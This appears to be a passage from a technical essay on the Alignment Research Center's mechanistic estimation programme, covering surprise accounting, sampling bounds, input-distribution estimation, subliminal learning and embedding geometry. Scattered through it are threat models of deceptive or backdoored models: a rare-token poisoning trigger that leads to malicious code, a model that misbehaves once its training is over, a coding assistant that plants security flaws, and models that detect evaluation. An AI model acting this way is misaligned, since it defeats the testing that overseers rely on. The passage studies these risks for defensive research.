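| Whether a model behaves nicely on a given prompt | Weights and prompt | Derive it |
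| How often "Obama" follows "Barack" in text | Writers | Accept it as a premise |
| Whether an outside calculator gives correct answers | The calculator | Accept it as a premise |
| How often a model behaves nicely in use | Weights and users' prompts | Derive it from the weights and a premise about the prompts |

This is a good reply to the second step of Matolcsi's argument. It treats niceness on known prompts and a word frequency as different kinds of fact, even though both show up as regularities in tests. It also makes ARC's programme easier to refute, because if ARC's methods fail on a chess program, ARC can't excuse the failure by calling the unexplained part an empirical regularity.

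The methods may not succeed. In the discussion of *Returning to ARC*, ARC's side concedes that it can't yet explain even the simplest networks to its own standard, and expects the mechanism of a chess model to be as hard to explain as that of a language model. A more modest first step would be to estimate, better than sampling does, the chance that White wins from a given position if both players move at random.

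ARC also thinks that it has largely escaped capacity allocation. It now imagines a family of estimators

$$G_m(X \mid \pi)$$

where $X$ is the quantity to estimate, $\pi$ is an explanation, and $m$ is the amount of computation. If $X$ is a fact about a random network, $\pi$ can be empty. For a trained network with a trillion parameters, ARC hopes for one explanation of about the same size that helps with typical questions about the network. A very specific question, one that takes $n$ bits to pick out, may need about $n$ further bits of advice. The search therefore doesn't have to choose which behaviours deserve an explanation. It records the structure that training puts into the network, and the estimator handles unstructured details by computing for longer.

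ARC proposes learning whatever facts about the outside world are needed to predict the model's loss. Because the model acquired its own knowledge by lowering that loss, ARC expects these facts to cover at least everything the model could have learned about its environment. Christiano's post lists separating "learning about the environment" from "testing computational machinery" among ARC's most ambitious goals, so ARC doesn't think it can do this yet.

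Some people have tried to avoid using facts about the world. One network could generate prompts from random noise, and another could classify the model's responses as catastrophic or not. The rate at which the second network classifies responses as catastrophic would then be a purely mathematical quantity. Matolcsi replied that this only moves the difficulty to the prompt generator, because developers have to train it on real data and somebody then has to explain it. An ARC researcher had hoped to leave the issue for later but came to agree that no realistic use in alignment can avoid it.

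The Alignment Research Center argues that facts about the data can be taken as given more readily than facts about the model, because gradient descent has heavily optimised the model's parameters to look good to people, and quite possibly to fool them, while nothing has optimised nature in this way. It makes an exception for data poisoning, in which someone plants text to influence a model. Text written by other AI systems is also harder to take as given, since training shaped those systems too.

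### A random function and a filtered corpus

A fact shouldn't be taken as given just because it is about the data. "The prompts in this collection are ones on which the model behaves nicely" is formally a statement about data, but assuming it would bring back the empty explanation. ARC responds by preferring simple facts. It wants to derive the model's performance from a huge collection of small ones, each like "'Obama' follows 'Barack'". That fact takes up a tiny part of the model's parameters, whereas "The model always behaves nicely when asked" is about as complicated as the model itself. On this view, nobody needs a rule for which facts are allowed, because simpler premises are preferred whenever they are available.

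Sometimes an explanation has to take as given a premise about as long as the full list of training labels. Suppose someone tosses a coin to put each of 1,000 made-up words into one of two classes, then trains a network until it classifies them all correctly. To explain its accuracy, a researcher needs a premise about the correct answers, and that premise will almost certainly have to be about as long as the full list, which takes 1,000 bits. There are $2^{1000}$ possible lists but fewer than $2^{980}$ descriptions shorter than 980 bits, so fewer than one list in a million can be shortened by more than 20 bits.

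ARC accepts the list as a brute fact in such a case, which a preference for simplicity allows more easily than a strict limit on the size of premises would. ARC argues that misaligned models are different because misalignment requires interesting internal work, such as planning or inference. It expects to derive the behaviour from that work, leaving a smaller hypothesis about the data. This is plausible for a model that schemes, but less obviously true of one that has merely memorised a harmful response to a particular phrase.

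Now suppose a cipher with a secret 128-bit key generated the list of classes. The list would look just as random to anyone without the key, but it would have a short description, namely the cipher and the key. If we prefer simple facts, we should prefer that description, although no practical search could find it. Trained networks could pose a similar problem, since most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled until its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. For this reason, the Alignment Research Center wants to watch structure appear during training rather than try to recover it all from the finished weights.

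The filtered corpus is a harder test. Suppose the data are produced by drawing prompts at random and discarding any on which the model $M$ isn't nice. $M$ is then nice on every prompt in the data, by construction. ARC concedes that this could be the true distribution, but replies that no Bayesian or machine-learning system would adopt such a complicated hypothesis.

The reply is convincing if the hypothesis has to include a full description of $M$. With GPT-3's 175 billion weights at 16 bits each, that takes 2.8 trillion bits. Suppose $M$ would misbehave on one unfiltered prompt in 1,000. Each nice response is then evidence for the filter worth

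$$\log_2 \frac{1}{0.999} \approx 0.00144 \text{ bits}$$

so the filter hypothesis would pay for itself only after about two quadrillion prompts.

But anyone explaining $M$ already has its weights. In a language with a short name for $M$, the same filter might take 50 bits to describe, plus the bits needed to define "nice". About 35,000 prompts would be enough to offset those 50 bits. The simplicity argument therefore seems to need an extra rule that a premise about the data must count the full description length of $M$, even though $M$ is already available. One could defend this rule on the grounds that most text was produced without $M$.

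Filters like this do exist, though. A company might keep only the conversations in which its chatbot behaved well. The filter hypothesis would then be true, and an estimator that rejected it would start from a false premise. This may still be the safer mistake. An estimator that assumed unfiltered prompts would predict about 35 bad responses in 35,000, but the records would contain none, and the mismatch would prompt someone to ask where the records came from. An estimator that could easily adopt the filter hypothesis would show no mismatch.

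### Putting a price on premises

"Prefer simpler facts" needs a unit of measurement before anyone can apply it. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) proposes one. The idea is to ask how surprising a behaviour still is once someone has the explanation, and to add the surprise of the explanation itself:

$$\text{total surprise} = \text{surprise of explanation} + \text{surprise given explanation}$$

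The surprise of the explanation is the number of things in it that just happened to work out, or equivalently the number of free choices it contains. Both terms are in bits, so a researcher can trade one against the other. Their sum resembles the Bayesian information criterion, a standard formula for comparing statistical models that penalizes every adjustable parameter as well as poor fit.

ARC developed surprise accounting partly from work on proofs about a small transformer's accuracy. Checking every possible input gives the exact accuracy but makes the proof very long, while a proof that accuracy is at least 0% is very short but worthless. Better understanding of the network leads to proofs between these extremes that are shorter for a given precision. But a proof has to allow for the worst possible interaction between parts of the network, which ARC considers hopeless for large models.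 Surprise accounting keeps the trade-off between length and precision without requiring a proof.

The worked example is a circuit of logic gates. Its eight inputs, each TRUE or FALSE, feed both a top half and a bottom half. Each half has seven AND or OR gates, with NOT gates scattered among them. A final gate combines the two halves. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 possible combinations of inputs.

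With no explanation, each output is a coin toss that came up TRUE, so the surprise is 256 bits. The simplest improvement is to notice that the final gate is an OR. This costs one bit, because it could have been an AND. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three times in four, which leaves

$$256 \times \log_2 \frac{1}{0.75} \approx 106.25 \text{ bits}$$

and a total of about 107.

The next pattern concerns the NOT gates, which can appear at 15 pairs of corresponding places in the two halves. In the eight pairs nearest the inputs, exactly one place has a NOT gate, and in the other seven, either both places have one or neither does. This pattern adds 15 bits to the explanation. It implies that the two halves disagree slightly more often than they agree, which raises the chance of TRUE from 75% to 78.125%. The last pattern is that wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half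 has an OR gate, and vice versa. This adds seven bits and completes the explanation. By a rule of logic, "not (A and B)" is the same as "(not A) or (not B)", so the bottom half always gives the opposite answer to the top half. One half is therefore always TRUE, so the final OR gate always outputs TRUE.

| What the explanation includes | Surprise of explanation | Surprise given explanation | Total |
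|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| Final OR gate | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Final OR gate and pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| All three patterns | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The third row matters for any automatic search. The pattern of NOT gates takes 15 bits to state and saves 15.08, a net saving of only 0.08 bits. Combined with the seven bits for the AND and OR gates, it removes all the remaining surprise. A search that rejected steps with little immediate benefit would stop at 107 bits instead of reaching 23.

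The circuit also shows how surprise accounting excludes an empty explanation. The premise "This circuit always outputs TRUE" is short, but its surprise depends on how unlikely it was in advance, not on its length in English. It fixes 256 outputs that could each have been TRUE or FALSE, so it adds exactly the 256 bits of surprise that it removes.

ARC also suggests a test for when to stop looking for a better explanation. If the total surprise equals the amount of optimisation that went into producing the behaviour, there is no reason to expect a better one. In the example, the designer made the bottom half by copying and negating the top half, so any further pattern would be accidental. Applying the test to a language model would require measuring how much optimisation its training performed, which is much harder than finding out how a small circuit was made.

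### Pricing a fact about nouns

The circuit involves no data, but the same accounts can include premises about text. Suppose a model assigns 1,000 nouns to two grammatical classes, such as masculine and feminine in French. If both classes are equally likely for each noun, listing the model's answers takes 1,000 bits.

Now suppose that the noun's ending predicts the answer 95% of the time, and that stating the rule takes 10 bits. The exceptions still need an explanation or a list. At a rate of 5%, they cost

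$$1000 \times \left(0.05\log_2\frac{1}{0.05} + 0.95\log_2\frac{1}{0.95}\right) \approx 286 \text{ bits}$$

so the total is about 296. The rule replaces most of the list, and the exceptions stay as brute facts until somebody finds a pattern in them. With fewer than 15 nouns, the rule would save less than the 10 bits it costs, and the plain list would be cheaper.

Someone might instead propose the premise that the model is always right. This may well be true, but it doesn't show which class a single noun belongs to:

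| Premises | Their cost | Cost of the remaining answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of the model's answers | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Rule about endings | 10 | 286 | 296 |
| "The model is always right" | A few bits | 1,000 | Just over 1,000 |
| "The model is always right" and the rule about endings | Slightly over 10 | 286 | Just over 296 |

The premise that a model is "always right" doesn't shorten an explanation unless the right answers are also listed. Once a rule describes most of those answers, all of the shortening comes from the rule. Similarly, "the model always behaves nicely" predicts no particular response without an account of nice behaviour in each situation, and that account contains the complexity. This supports ARC's view that such a premise only seems simple.

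These accounts also give an answer, at least for some cases, to Matolcsi's question about where to stop. When a network memorises facts, ARC accepts a lookup table as a good enough explanation if no other explanation has a lower total. "Obama" after "Barack" can therefore stay in the table, but the noun classes can't, because the rule has a lower total.

However, the 296 bits describe the model's answers, not necessarily how it produces them. As with 17 × 24, the answers alone don't show whether the model memorised each case or used a general rule, and neither does a low bit count.

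### Cheap premises that could do harm

Nobody has proved that simplicity separates harmless premises from those that hide misbehaviour. One difficulty is that surprise depends on what someone expected. Suppose that nearly any reasonably trained model would behave well on 999 test prompts out of 1,000. A model that behaves well on all 1,000 then carries only 1.44 bits of surprise. If it behaves well because of a deceptive plan that takes 100 bits to describe, including the plan in the explanation adds more bits than it could remove in surprise.

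Starting from a random network changes the calculation. Almost no random network produces readable sentences, let alone polite ones, so the model's good behaviour is enormously surprising, and a 100-bit plan could easily remove more than 100 bits of that surprise. ARC's estimators do start from random networks. But a search could first explain the model's general fluency and politeness, leaving too little surprise in its test results to justify looking for the deceptive plan. This is a numerical form of Matolcsi's objection to copying training. ARC would have to answer that the explanation covers all the structure training put into the network, including structure that isn't needed to explain a particular test result.

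Planted text raises a different difficulty, because a fact about it can be as short as one about ordinary text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, naming one token takes about 16 bits and naming a pair takes about 31, so stating that "Obama" follows "Barack", and how often, takes somewhat more than 31 bits. If an attacker plants text in which a rare token always comes before the start of a malicious program, describing that pattern takes about as many bits. The premise doesn't exactly hide the misbehaviour, since an estimator that had it would predict malicious output after the rare token. But nobody will read billions of premises, so the danger would come to light only if someone asked the estimator about prompts containing the token, or about a set of prompts in which it was common enough to matter.

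The number of bits needed to state each of these premises depends on the description language. The usual measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string. In the Alignment Research Center's definition, the program runs on a fixed universal machine. Changing the machine changes the length of every description by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates between the two machines. The constant doesn't matter for a premise that takes trillions of bits to state, but it can easily matter for one that takes 10 or 30. The noun rule is short only in a language that can refer to word endings, and "behaves nicely" is short in English because English speakers already share a rich idea of what it means.

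The choice of language can therefore determine which premises have short descriptions. Fixing the language before anyone examines the model is a partial safeguard, because then nobody can add a one-bit symbol for whatever they would rather not explain. But whoever fixes the language still influences the result. ARC plans to represent facts about the world with the same kinds of flexible structure that machine learning uses, so in practice the person who designs that structure would determine how long each fact's description is. Shorter descriptions may often be less dangerous in such a system, but researchers would have to test this.

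The Alignment Research Center (ARC) expects to test it fairly quickly, but only once ARC can explain networks in purely computational settings. In an earlier post, ARC identified the search for sufficiently specific explanations as the natural candidate for the plan's main technical risk, and acknowledged that there was no simple, intuitive reason to expect that search to succeed. Matolcsi, who was no longer following the work closely, welcomed the 2026 update but did not reply to its arguments.

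## Estimating the data from samples while deriving the model's behaviour

In practice, a premise about what people write comes from counting things in a sample of text. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) refuses to rely on samples in this way when it studies a model. In June 2026, ARC researcher Michael Winer described an approach that allows sampling for one part of the problem. Researchers learn the distribution of inputs from samples, then derive from the weights what the model does with those inputs.

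Suppose someone wants to know how often a model misbehaves. As before, $D$ is the true distribution of prompts, and $g$ now equals 1 on prompts where the model misbehaves and 0 elsewhere. The researcher fits a description $\hat D$ to a sample of prompts and gives it, together with the weights $w$, to an estimator $G$. The error of the result has two parts:

$$G(w,\hat D)-\mathbb{E}_{D}[g]=\underbrace{G(w,\hat D)-\mathbb{E}_{\hat D}[g]}_{\text{error about the model}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\hat D}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{D}[g]}_{\text{error about the data}}$$

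Nearly all of ARC's work so far concerns the error about the model. Winer writes that ARC has spent very little time thinking concretely about real data, although the problem has recently become a series of definite technical questions.

ARC's rule against extrapolation covers the model and everything computed from it. For example, an estimator may not measure the correlation between two neurons on 100 inputs and assume the correlation holds on other inputs. Winer's reason is that deception could come from how harmless-looking parts work together, so the parts deserve no more trust than the whole. An estimator may still choose at random which cases to examine, as long as it doesn't assume the remaining cases resemble those it examined.

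### The matching sampling principle

A method that never extrapolates could easily be less accurate than one that does. ARC's standard is that the method that never extrapolates should be at least as accurate for the same amount of computation. Eric Neyman states this as a conjecture, called the matching sampling principle, in *ARC progress update* (2025).

Let $f(c,x;w)$ be the output of a network with weights $w$, where $x$ is a random input and $c$ specifies a question about the network. The conjecture is that every architecture has an estimator $G$, and every set of weights has an explanation $\pi$ no longer than the weights themselves, such that for any $N$ the estimator takes about as long as $N$ runs of the network and satisfies

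$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(G(w,\pi,c,N)-\mathbb{E}_x[f(c,x;w)]\big)^2\Big]\le\frac{1}{N}\,\mathbb{E}_c\big[\operatorname{Var}_x f(c,x;w)\big]$$

The right-hand side is the expected squared error of estimating the network's average output from $N$ random inputs. The estimator must also be mechanistic, meaning it must obey the rule against extrapolation, though ARC has not formally defined this requirement. The question $c$ is included because without it the explanation could simply contain the answer.

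An explanation would be useless if nobody could find it. Neyman therefore gives another version of the principle, in which a second process tracks the network's training and builds the explanation as training goes on. If that took as much computation as the training itself, the total computation would double, which Neyman considers well worth it to avoid a catastrophe.

One of Neyman's examples shows why the principle might be true. A simple argument suggests that a logic circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 on 50% of inputs, but the real figure is 49%. Detecting the difference by sampling takes about 10,000 inputs. Suppose the explanation includes the fact that only the first ten bits affect the output. The estimator then has only 1,024 cases to check and can check them all. If it can check only 512, it can count the rest as half ones and half zeros. Its typical error is then about 1.1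 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for 512 random samples.

The gain can be far larger for rare events. In another of Neyman's examples, a detector reports a catastrophe only when three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Multiplying the three probabilities gives $10^{-18}$, a rate too low to measure by counting catastrophes in a sample. But whether the conditions are independent depends partly on the inputs. If one prompt in ten million met all three conditions, the true rate would be $10^{-7}$, a hundred billion times higher, and each condition could still hold one time in a million. The answer could then be badly wrong even if the analysis of the network were correct, and a sample of a million prompts would contain no such prompt about nine times in ten.

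ARC has made the most progress where the input distribution is known and doesn't have to be estimated from samples. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied plain layered networks with random weights and Gaussian inputs. Their method starts with the means and covariances of the inputs, and its more detailed versions add higher-order statistics called cumulants. It calculates how each layer changes these statistics to estimate the network's average output. They proved that, for networks of fixed depth and sufficiently precise estimates, the method is faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width.

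In tests on networks 256 units wide, the method beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. Wu and colleagues also tested rare events by making the last layer fire only above a threshold of 3. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples, the method estimated probabilities near one in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%. A sample of that size would have a 99% chance of containing no firings.

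All of this is for untrained networks, and Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* acknowledges that even this first step is incomplete, because the methods break down as networks get deeper. The Alignment Research Center explains that training makes estimation harder by giving importance to particular high-order patterns that the method leaves out. Its *AlgZoo* says that matching the performance of sampling on a trained network of just 432 parameters would be a major breakthrough. Wu and colleagues list input distributions that researchers can only sample from as a separate open problem.

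### A threshold and a thousand inputs

In Winer's simplest example of the division of labour, each input is a single number drawn from a normal distribution with a known variance and an unknown mean. Suppose the variance is 1, the true mean is 0, and the model fires whenever its input $x$ exceeds 3. The model then fires with probability 0.00135. A researcher who doesn't know the mean has 1,000 inputs to estimate this rate from.

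The obvious method is to run the model on all 1,000 inputs and count. On average it fires 1.35 times, so the estimate is usually 0, 0.001 or 0.002, and its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.00135\times 0.99865}{1000}}\approx 0.00116$$

which is nearly as large as the rate itself. About a quarter of the time the model doesn't fire at all, and the researcher would conclude that it never does.

The alternative is to use the inputs only to estimate the mean, and to get the threshold from the model's weights. The average of 1,000 inputs has a standard error of $1/\sqrt{1000}$, or about 0.032. If the average comes out at 0.03, the researcher calculates how often a normal variable with a mean of 0.03 exceeds 3, which is 0.00149. Near the true mean, the tail probability changes by 0.00443 for every unit change in the mean (the height of the normal curve at 3), so the standard error of this estimate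 is

$$0.00443\times 0.032\approx 0.00014$$

Counting would need about 69,000 inputs to do as well.

The improvement comes from using information that counting throws away. An input of 2.9 and an input of −2 both count as "didn't fire", but they are different evidence about the mean. For normal inputs with a known variance, the squared error of the second method in large samples is $\rho^2$ times that of counting, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the model's input and its output. In this case $\rho$ is about 0.12, so $\rho^2$ is about 1/69. If the output were a straight-line function of the input, $\rho^2$ would be 1 and the second method would be no better than counting. Deriving the model's behaviour improves only the constant, since the squared error is still inversely proportional to the sample size, as Winer points out.

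### The wrong family of distributions

The calculation depends on the inputs really being normal. Suppose that they follow a Student t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, scaled so that its variance is also 1. This is another symmetrical, bell-shaped curve, but it produces extreme values much more often. The true firing rate is then about 0.0069, five times as high. A researcher who still assumes a normal distribution gets the following results, shown as the average estimate and its standard error:

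| True inputs | Sample size | True rate | Counting | Estimating the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1,000 | 0.00135 | 0.00135 ± 0.00116 | 0.00135 ± 0.00014 |
| Student t | 1,000 | 0.0069 | 0.0069 ± 0.0026 | 0.00135 ± 0.00014 |
| Student t | 1,000,000 | 0.0069 | 0.00692 ± 0.00008 | 0.001350 ± 0.000004 |

With more data, the second method's estimate settles on the wrong number, and from about 220 inputs onwards counting is more accurate. The error comes entirely from the researcher's description of the data, since the model does fire exactly when $x$ exceeds 3.

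This particular mistake is easy to catch by looking at the sample. Among 1,000 inputs, a normal distribution would produce an average of 0.06 that lie more than 4 from the mean, while the Student t distribution produces about six. The researcher could then switch to a broader family that includes both distributions and estimate the heaviness of the tails as well, though this would make the estimates somewhat less precise.

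But a sample can only correct a description where the sample has inputs. If the model fired above 5 instead of 3, the normal distribution would imply a rate of one in 3.5 million, and the Student t distribution one in about 620. At higher thresholds, the two disagree even more, and there are fewer inputs to help choose between them. This is awkward for ARC, because the case for mechanistic estimates is strongest for very rare events, whose estimated rates depend most on the assumed shape of the tails.

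Winer accepts that the method probably needs a prior, which is an initial weighting of the possible input distributions. One suggestion is a Gaussian with an unknown mean and a particular pattern of covariances. Real prompts would need a far more flexible prior, and nobody knows how to choose one that gives accurate tails.

### Why trust nature more than a model?

Winer considers it too dangerous to extrapolate from a model's behaviour but acceptable to extrapolate from a sample of prompts. His reason, as described earlier, is that training may have shaped the weights to look good to us, while nothing has shaped nature that way.

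The argument's assumptions hold better for some models than for others. Nothing has shaped a random network to mislead anyone, so refusing to extrapolate from its outputs is only practice for harder cases. A base model's training rewards accurate prediction of text, whether or not the result looks good. The argument fits best for models that developers have trained further on tasks and human judgements. *Returning to ARC* argues that penalising bad behaviour may produce models that still seek reward and try harder to avoid the penalty. It adds that current AI systems can already detect when someone is evaluating them. If so, their behaviour in tests is poor evidence of how they behave elsewhere.

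Data can be hard to learn even if nobody designed it to fool us, as the Student t example shows. An accidental error in describing the data can also do harm if the model misbehaves only on certain prompts. Suppose the description $\hat D$ leaves out one prompt in 1,000, perhaps because those prompts mention events that happened after the sample was collected. For most models this hardly matters. But a model that misbehaves only when a prompt shows that its training is over would misbehave on exactly those prompts. We would estimate a misbehaviour rate of zero when the true rate was one in 1,000, even though nobody had tampered with anything. The Good-Turing estimate can suggest how much a sample has missed, but not what a model will do with the missing prompts.

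Researchers can partly address this problem by using their analysis of the model to decide which data to collect. If the weights show that the model treats prompts about recent events differently, they can look for more such prompts, or calculate the misbehaviour rate under several assumptions about how common those prompts are. The two kinds of evidence stay separate, but researchers no longer finish studying the data before they turn to the model.

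### Text that earlier models wrote

Winer accepts data poisoning as an exception, but poisoning requires an attacker, and a much larger part of the data now comes from trained models without anyone planning an attack. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran a detection program on 10,000 English-language web pages that the Pew Research Center had collected in July 2026. They found significant signs of AI authorship on 10% of all the pages, and on more than a third of those published since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The program makes mistakes, but probably too few to change the overall result, since it flagged only about 1% of .com pages from early 2021, when chatbots had written almost nothing.

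The share is higher among new articles. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports an analysis of 55,400 web addresses by the firm Graphite, which found that primarily AI-generated pieces made up 48% of new articles within two years of ChatGPT's release and have stayed around half since early 2025.

Chatbots have already changed the statistics of the language. Bestvater and colleagues counted a set of words that chatbots favour, such as "delve" and "tapestry", on pages published after ChatGPT's release. The rate rose from about 12 per 10,000 words in early 2023 to 26 in early 2026, and the use of em dashes roughly doubled. Some of the increase may come from people who have picked up the habits of chatbots. A model trained on this text will learn word frequencies that come partly from the training of earlier models.

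A researcher can still estimate those frequencies by counting. A sample of 10,000 words measures how common "delve" is equally well whoever wrote them, but there is less reason to assume that the rest of the text is like the sample when a model wrote it. For example, a coding assistant might insert a security flaw only into programs for one particular company. A random sample of its code would look clean, so a description of the data based on that sample would omit the flaw. ARC's rule is meant to prevent this kind of mistake about the model under study, and the mistake is just as possible when the model wrote the data.

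A researcher who applied the rule consistently would also have to explain the models that wrote the text, and usually only the companies that made those models have their weights. Most AI-written text is presumably as harmless as it looks, but that is a judgement about trained systems, and Winer's argument doesn't support it.

### Preferences hidden in numbers

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues discovered subliminal learning, which raises a different problem with separating facts about data from facts about models. They instructed a language model (the teacher) to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then trained a second copy of the same model (the student) on only those numbers, and it also came to prefer owls.

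In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with other animals. They asked the teacher to continue lists of random three-digit numbers and discarded every answer that contained anything else. They then fine-tuned a student on 10,000 of the remaining answers and asked it questions such as what its favourite animal was. In one setting, with a wolf-loving teacher and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, the chance that the student mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%.

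The effect works mainly when the teacher and the student start from the same model. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation. They found that an instruction such as "You love cats" changes the teacher's internal activity in much the same way as adding one fixed list of numbers to it. They call this list a steering vector, and estimate it as

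$$v_{\text{teacher}}=\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[h(\text{trait instruction},x)-h(\text{neutral instruction},x)\big]$$

where $h$ is the model's internal activity and $x$ ranges over the prompts. The vector makes the model favour cats, but it also slightly changes which numbers the model writes. A student that learns to reproduce those numbers acquires a similar vector, and with it the preference for cats.

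Their interventions support this account. When Blank and colleagues removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, nearly all of the effect on the student disappeared. Resetting the student's activity along its own learned vector to what it had been before training removed more than half of the effect. The vector's influence on numbers is specific to the model. Adding the vector for a trait to OLMo, a model from another developer, made OLMo worse at predicting the numbers that Qwen wrote under the same trait.

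Suppose that loving wolves makes a teacher model write 7 after 3 in 11% of cases instead of 10%. Among 10,000 cases there would be about 100 extra sevens, which is more than three standard errors and enough to detect by counting. But the sevens have nothing to do with wolves, and a student built on a different model could learn the same frequency without acquiring any interest in wolves.

The student has its new preference because the numbers are ones this particular base model writes when someone adds this particular vector. This is a fact about data, but it mentions the model. Listing the probability of every digit in every context would avoid mentioning the model, but the list would be enormous and wouldn't show which entries matter. Preferring simple facts therefore favours a premise that mentions a model, much as it did with the filtered corpus.

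It is unclear how often this matters in practice. Nief and colleagues found the effect only when they trained the student with LoRA, which adds a restricted correction to the weights, and not when they updated all of the weights. The effect was strongest when the correction was of intermediate complexity. It also depended on the wording around the question. In the setting that produced 50.4%, the figure was only 12.9% when they left out the standard opening instruction used in the student's training.

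Other results suggest that the effect is broader than it sounds. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found that students sometimes pick up a preference similar but not identical to the teacher's. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that training on number sequences can also affect the images a model represents and generates. However, most of its experiments use one model and simple preferences, such as those for animals and colours, and it leaves open whether social biases spread in the same way.

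Subliminal learning is also less of a threat to the division of labour than it may seem, because it concerns how the student got its weights. After training, the preference for wolves is in those weights, so an estimator that could analyse them properly would predict the answer "wolf" without any information about the numbers. The difficulty is in explaining why training on numbers produced that preference, or why the student predicts the teacher's numbers so well. ARC can't avoid the second question, because it plans to build its explanations during training and to learn the facts about the data needed to predict the loss.

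### A network that generates the inputs

The proposal to have a second network generate the prompts replaces the unknown input distribution with a known calculation. If a generator $k$ with weights $u$ turns random noise $z$ into a realistic input, the rate of misbehaviour is

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{N}(0,I)}\big[g\big(k(z;u)\big)\big]$$

If $g$ is also a defined calculation, ARC's methods could apply in principle. Neyman gives the example of one network that generates animal pictures from noise and another that classifies them. Winer suggests a prior based on diffusion models, which generate data from noise in many small steps.

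The threshold example already contained a tiny generator. Estimating the mean as $\hat\mu$ and assuming a normal distribution amounts to producing inputs by the formula $x=\hat\mu+z$. That generator was too simple for the Student t inputs, but a slightly richer one reproduces them exactly:

$$x=\frac{z_0}{\sqrt{z_1^2+z_2^2+z_3^2}}$$

where the four $z$'s are independent standard normal variables. Someone who had this formula could calculate the true firing rate of 0.0069 without running the model. A flexible network might learn something close to it, provided that the sample contained enough extreme inputs to learn from.

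As Matolcsi objected, someone then has to explain the generator. A generator of realistic prompts would itself be a large language model, and ARC can't yet explain a trained network with 432 parameters. One defender replied that if ARC can explain a model during training with little extra compute, it can do the same for the generator. If ARC's methods work, this reasonably answers the concern about compute.

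Calculating how often a model misbehaves on a generator's prompts doesn't show that the generator is accurate. If the generator never produces the prompts that make the model misbehave, the calculated rate will be zero, however well anyone understands both networks. A researcher could check the generator by comparing a sample of its prompts with a sample of real ones. But assuming that the rest of its output resembles the sample means extrapolating from the behaviour of a trained network, which ARC's rule forbids. Under that rule, the researcher would have to derive from the generator's weights how often it produces each kind of prompt, then compare those figures with counts of real prompts. This would work for common prompts but not for very rare ones, because there would be no real counts to compare with.

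No practical generator can produce some dangerous inputs. Neyman mentions a model that behaves catastrophically only when it encounters the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that cryptographers published as a challenge. Developers would want to train that behaviour away even if they couldn't factorise the number. To do this, they would need a description of possible inputs that includes ones nobody can produce, and they couldn't get that from any sample of existing text.

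In the discussion of *Returning to ARC*, Christiano accepts that ARC will have to describe the real world with learned hypotheses, because nobody can describe it formally without machine learning, and that the plan then depends on how well those hypotheses generalise to new situations. Most alignment research adjusts the training process and hopes that the model's good behaviour will generalise beyond it. ARC instead relies on the hypotheses generalising. It wants to write a loss function that covers situations outside the training distribution, including ones that nobody can create in a laboratory, and to train the model on that.

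Developers would then still need a hypothesis about the data that generalises well, but they would not have to hope that the model does, because they could use mechanistic analysis to work out how it behaves if the hypothesis is true. Christiano wants this mainly because competitive training may reliably produce models that game the training, whatever developers adjust. A network trained only to predict prompts has had less pressure to please people than a chatbot has, which is some reason to trust it more, although it could still be wrong about prompts that nobody has sent yet.

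## Explaining the statistics themselves

The third way to treat a training-data statistic is to derive it from something else, so that the explanation no longer has to assume or measure it. The best-developed example concerns the months. A language model represents each month as a long list of numbers. When researchers plot the twelve lists as points, the months lie roughly on a circle, in calendar order. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) traces this circle to the way people write about the months, and traces that in turn to the seasons.

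### From counts to a circle

Their theory starts with word embedding models such as word2vec, which are much simpler than GPT-2. They learn one fixed list of numbers for each word, its embedding, and they learn it from co-occurrence alone. Let $P_i$ be the frequency of word $i$, and $P_{ij}$ the frequency with which words $i$ and $j$ occur near each other (within 16 words, with closer pairs counting for more). The normalised co-occurrence of the two words is

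$$M_{ij}=\frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)}$$

This value is zero if the words occur together as often as chance would predict and positive if they do so more often, and it always lies between −2 and 2. In the four-sentence corpus, where "near" meant "in the same sentence", "happy" and "smile" appeared together in two sentences, when chance would predict one, so their entry is 1/1.5, or 0.67. "Barack" and "smile" appeared together in one, when chance would predict 1.5, so their entry is −0.5/1.25, or −0.4.

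Earlier work by Karkada and others showed that training a word embedding model is approximately equivalent to finding the strongest patterns in this table, which are the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. A pattern assigns a number to every word. It is an eigenvector if multiplying the table by it only rescales it, and the scaling factor is its eigenvalue. Each coordinate of a word's embedding is the word's number in one of the strongest patterns, multiplied by the square root of that pattern's eigenvalue.

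Karkada and colleagues then assume a symmetry. The entry for two months depends only on the interval between them, so January and February have the same entry as June and July. Write $C(d)$ for the entry of two months that are $d$ months apart. Now multiply the table by a wave that completes $k$ cycles a year, with the value $\cos(2\pi km/12)$ in month $m$. The result for month $m$ is

$$\sum_{d}C(d)\cos\frac{2\pi k(m+d)}{12}=\Big[\sum_{d}C(d)\cos\frac{2\pi kd}{12}\Big]\cos\frac{2\pi km}{12}$$

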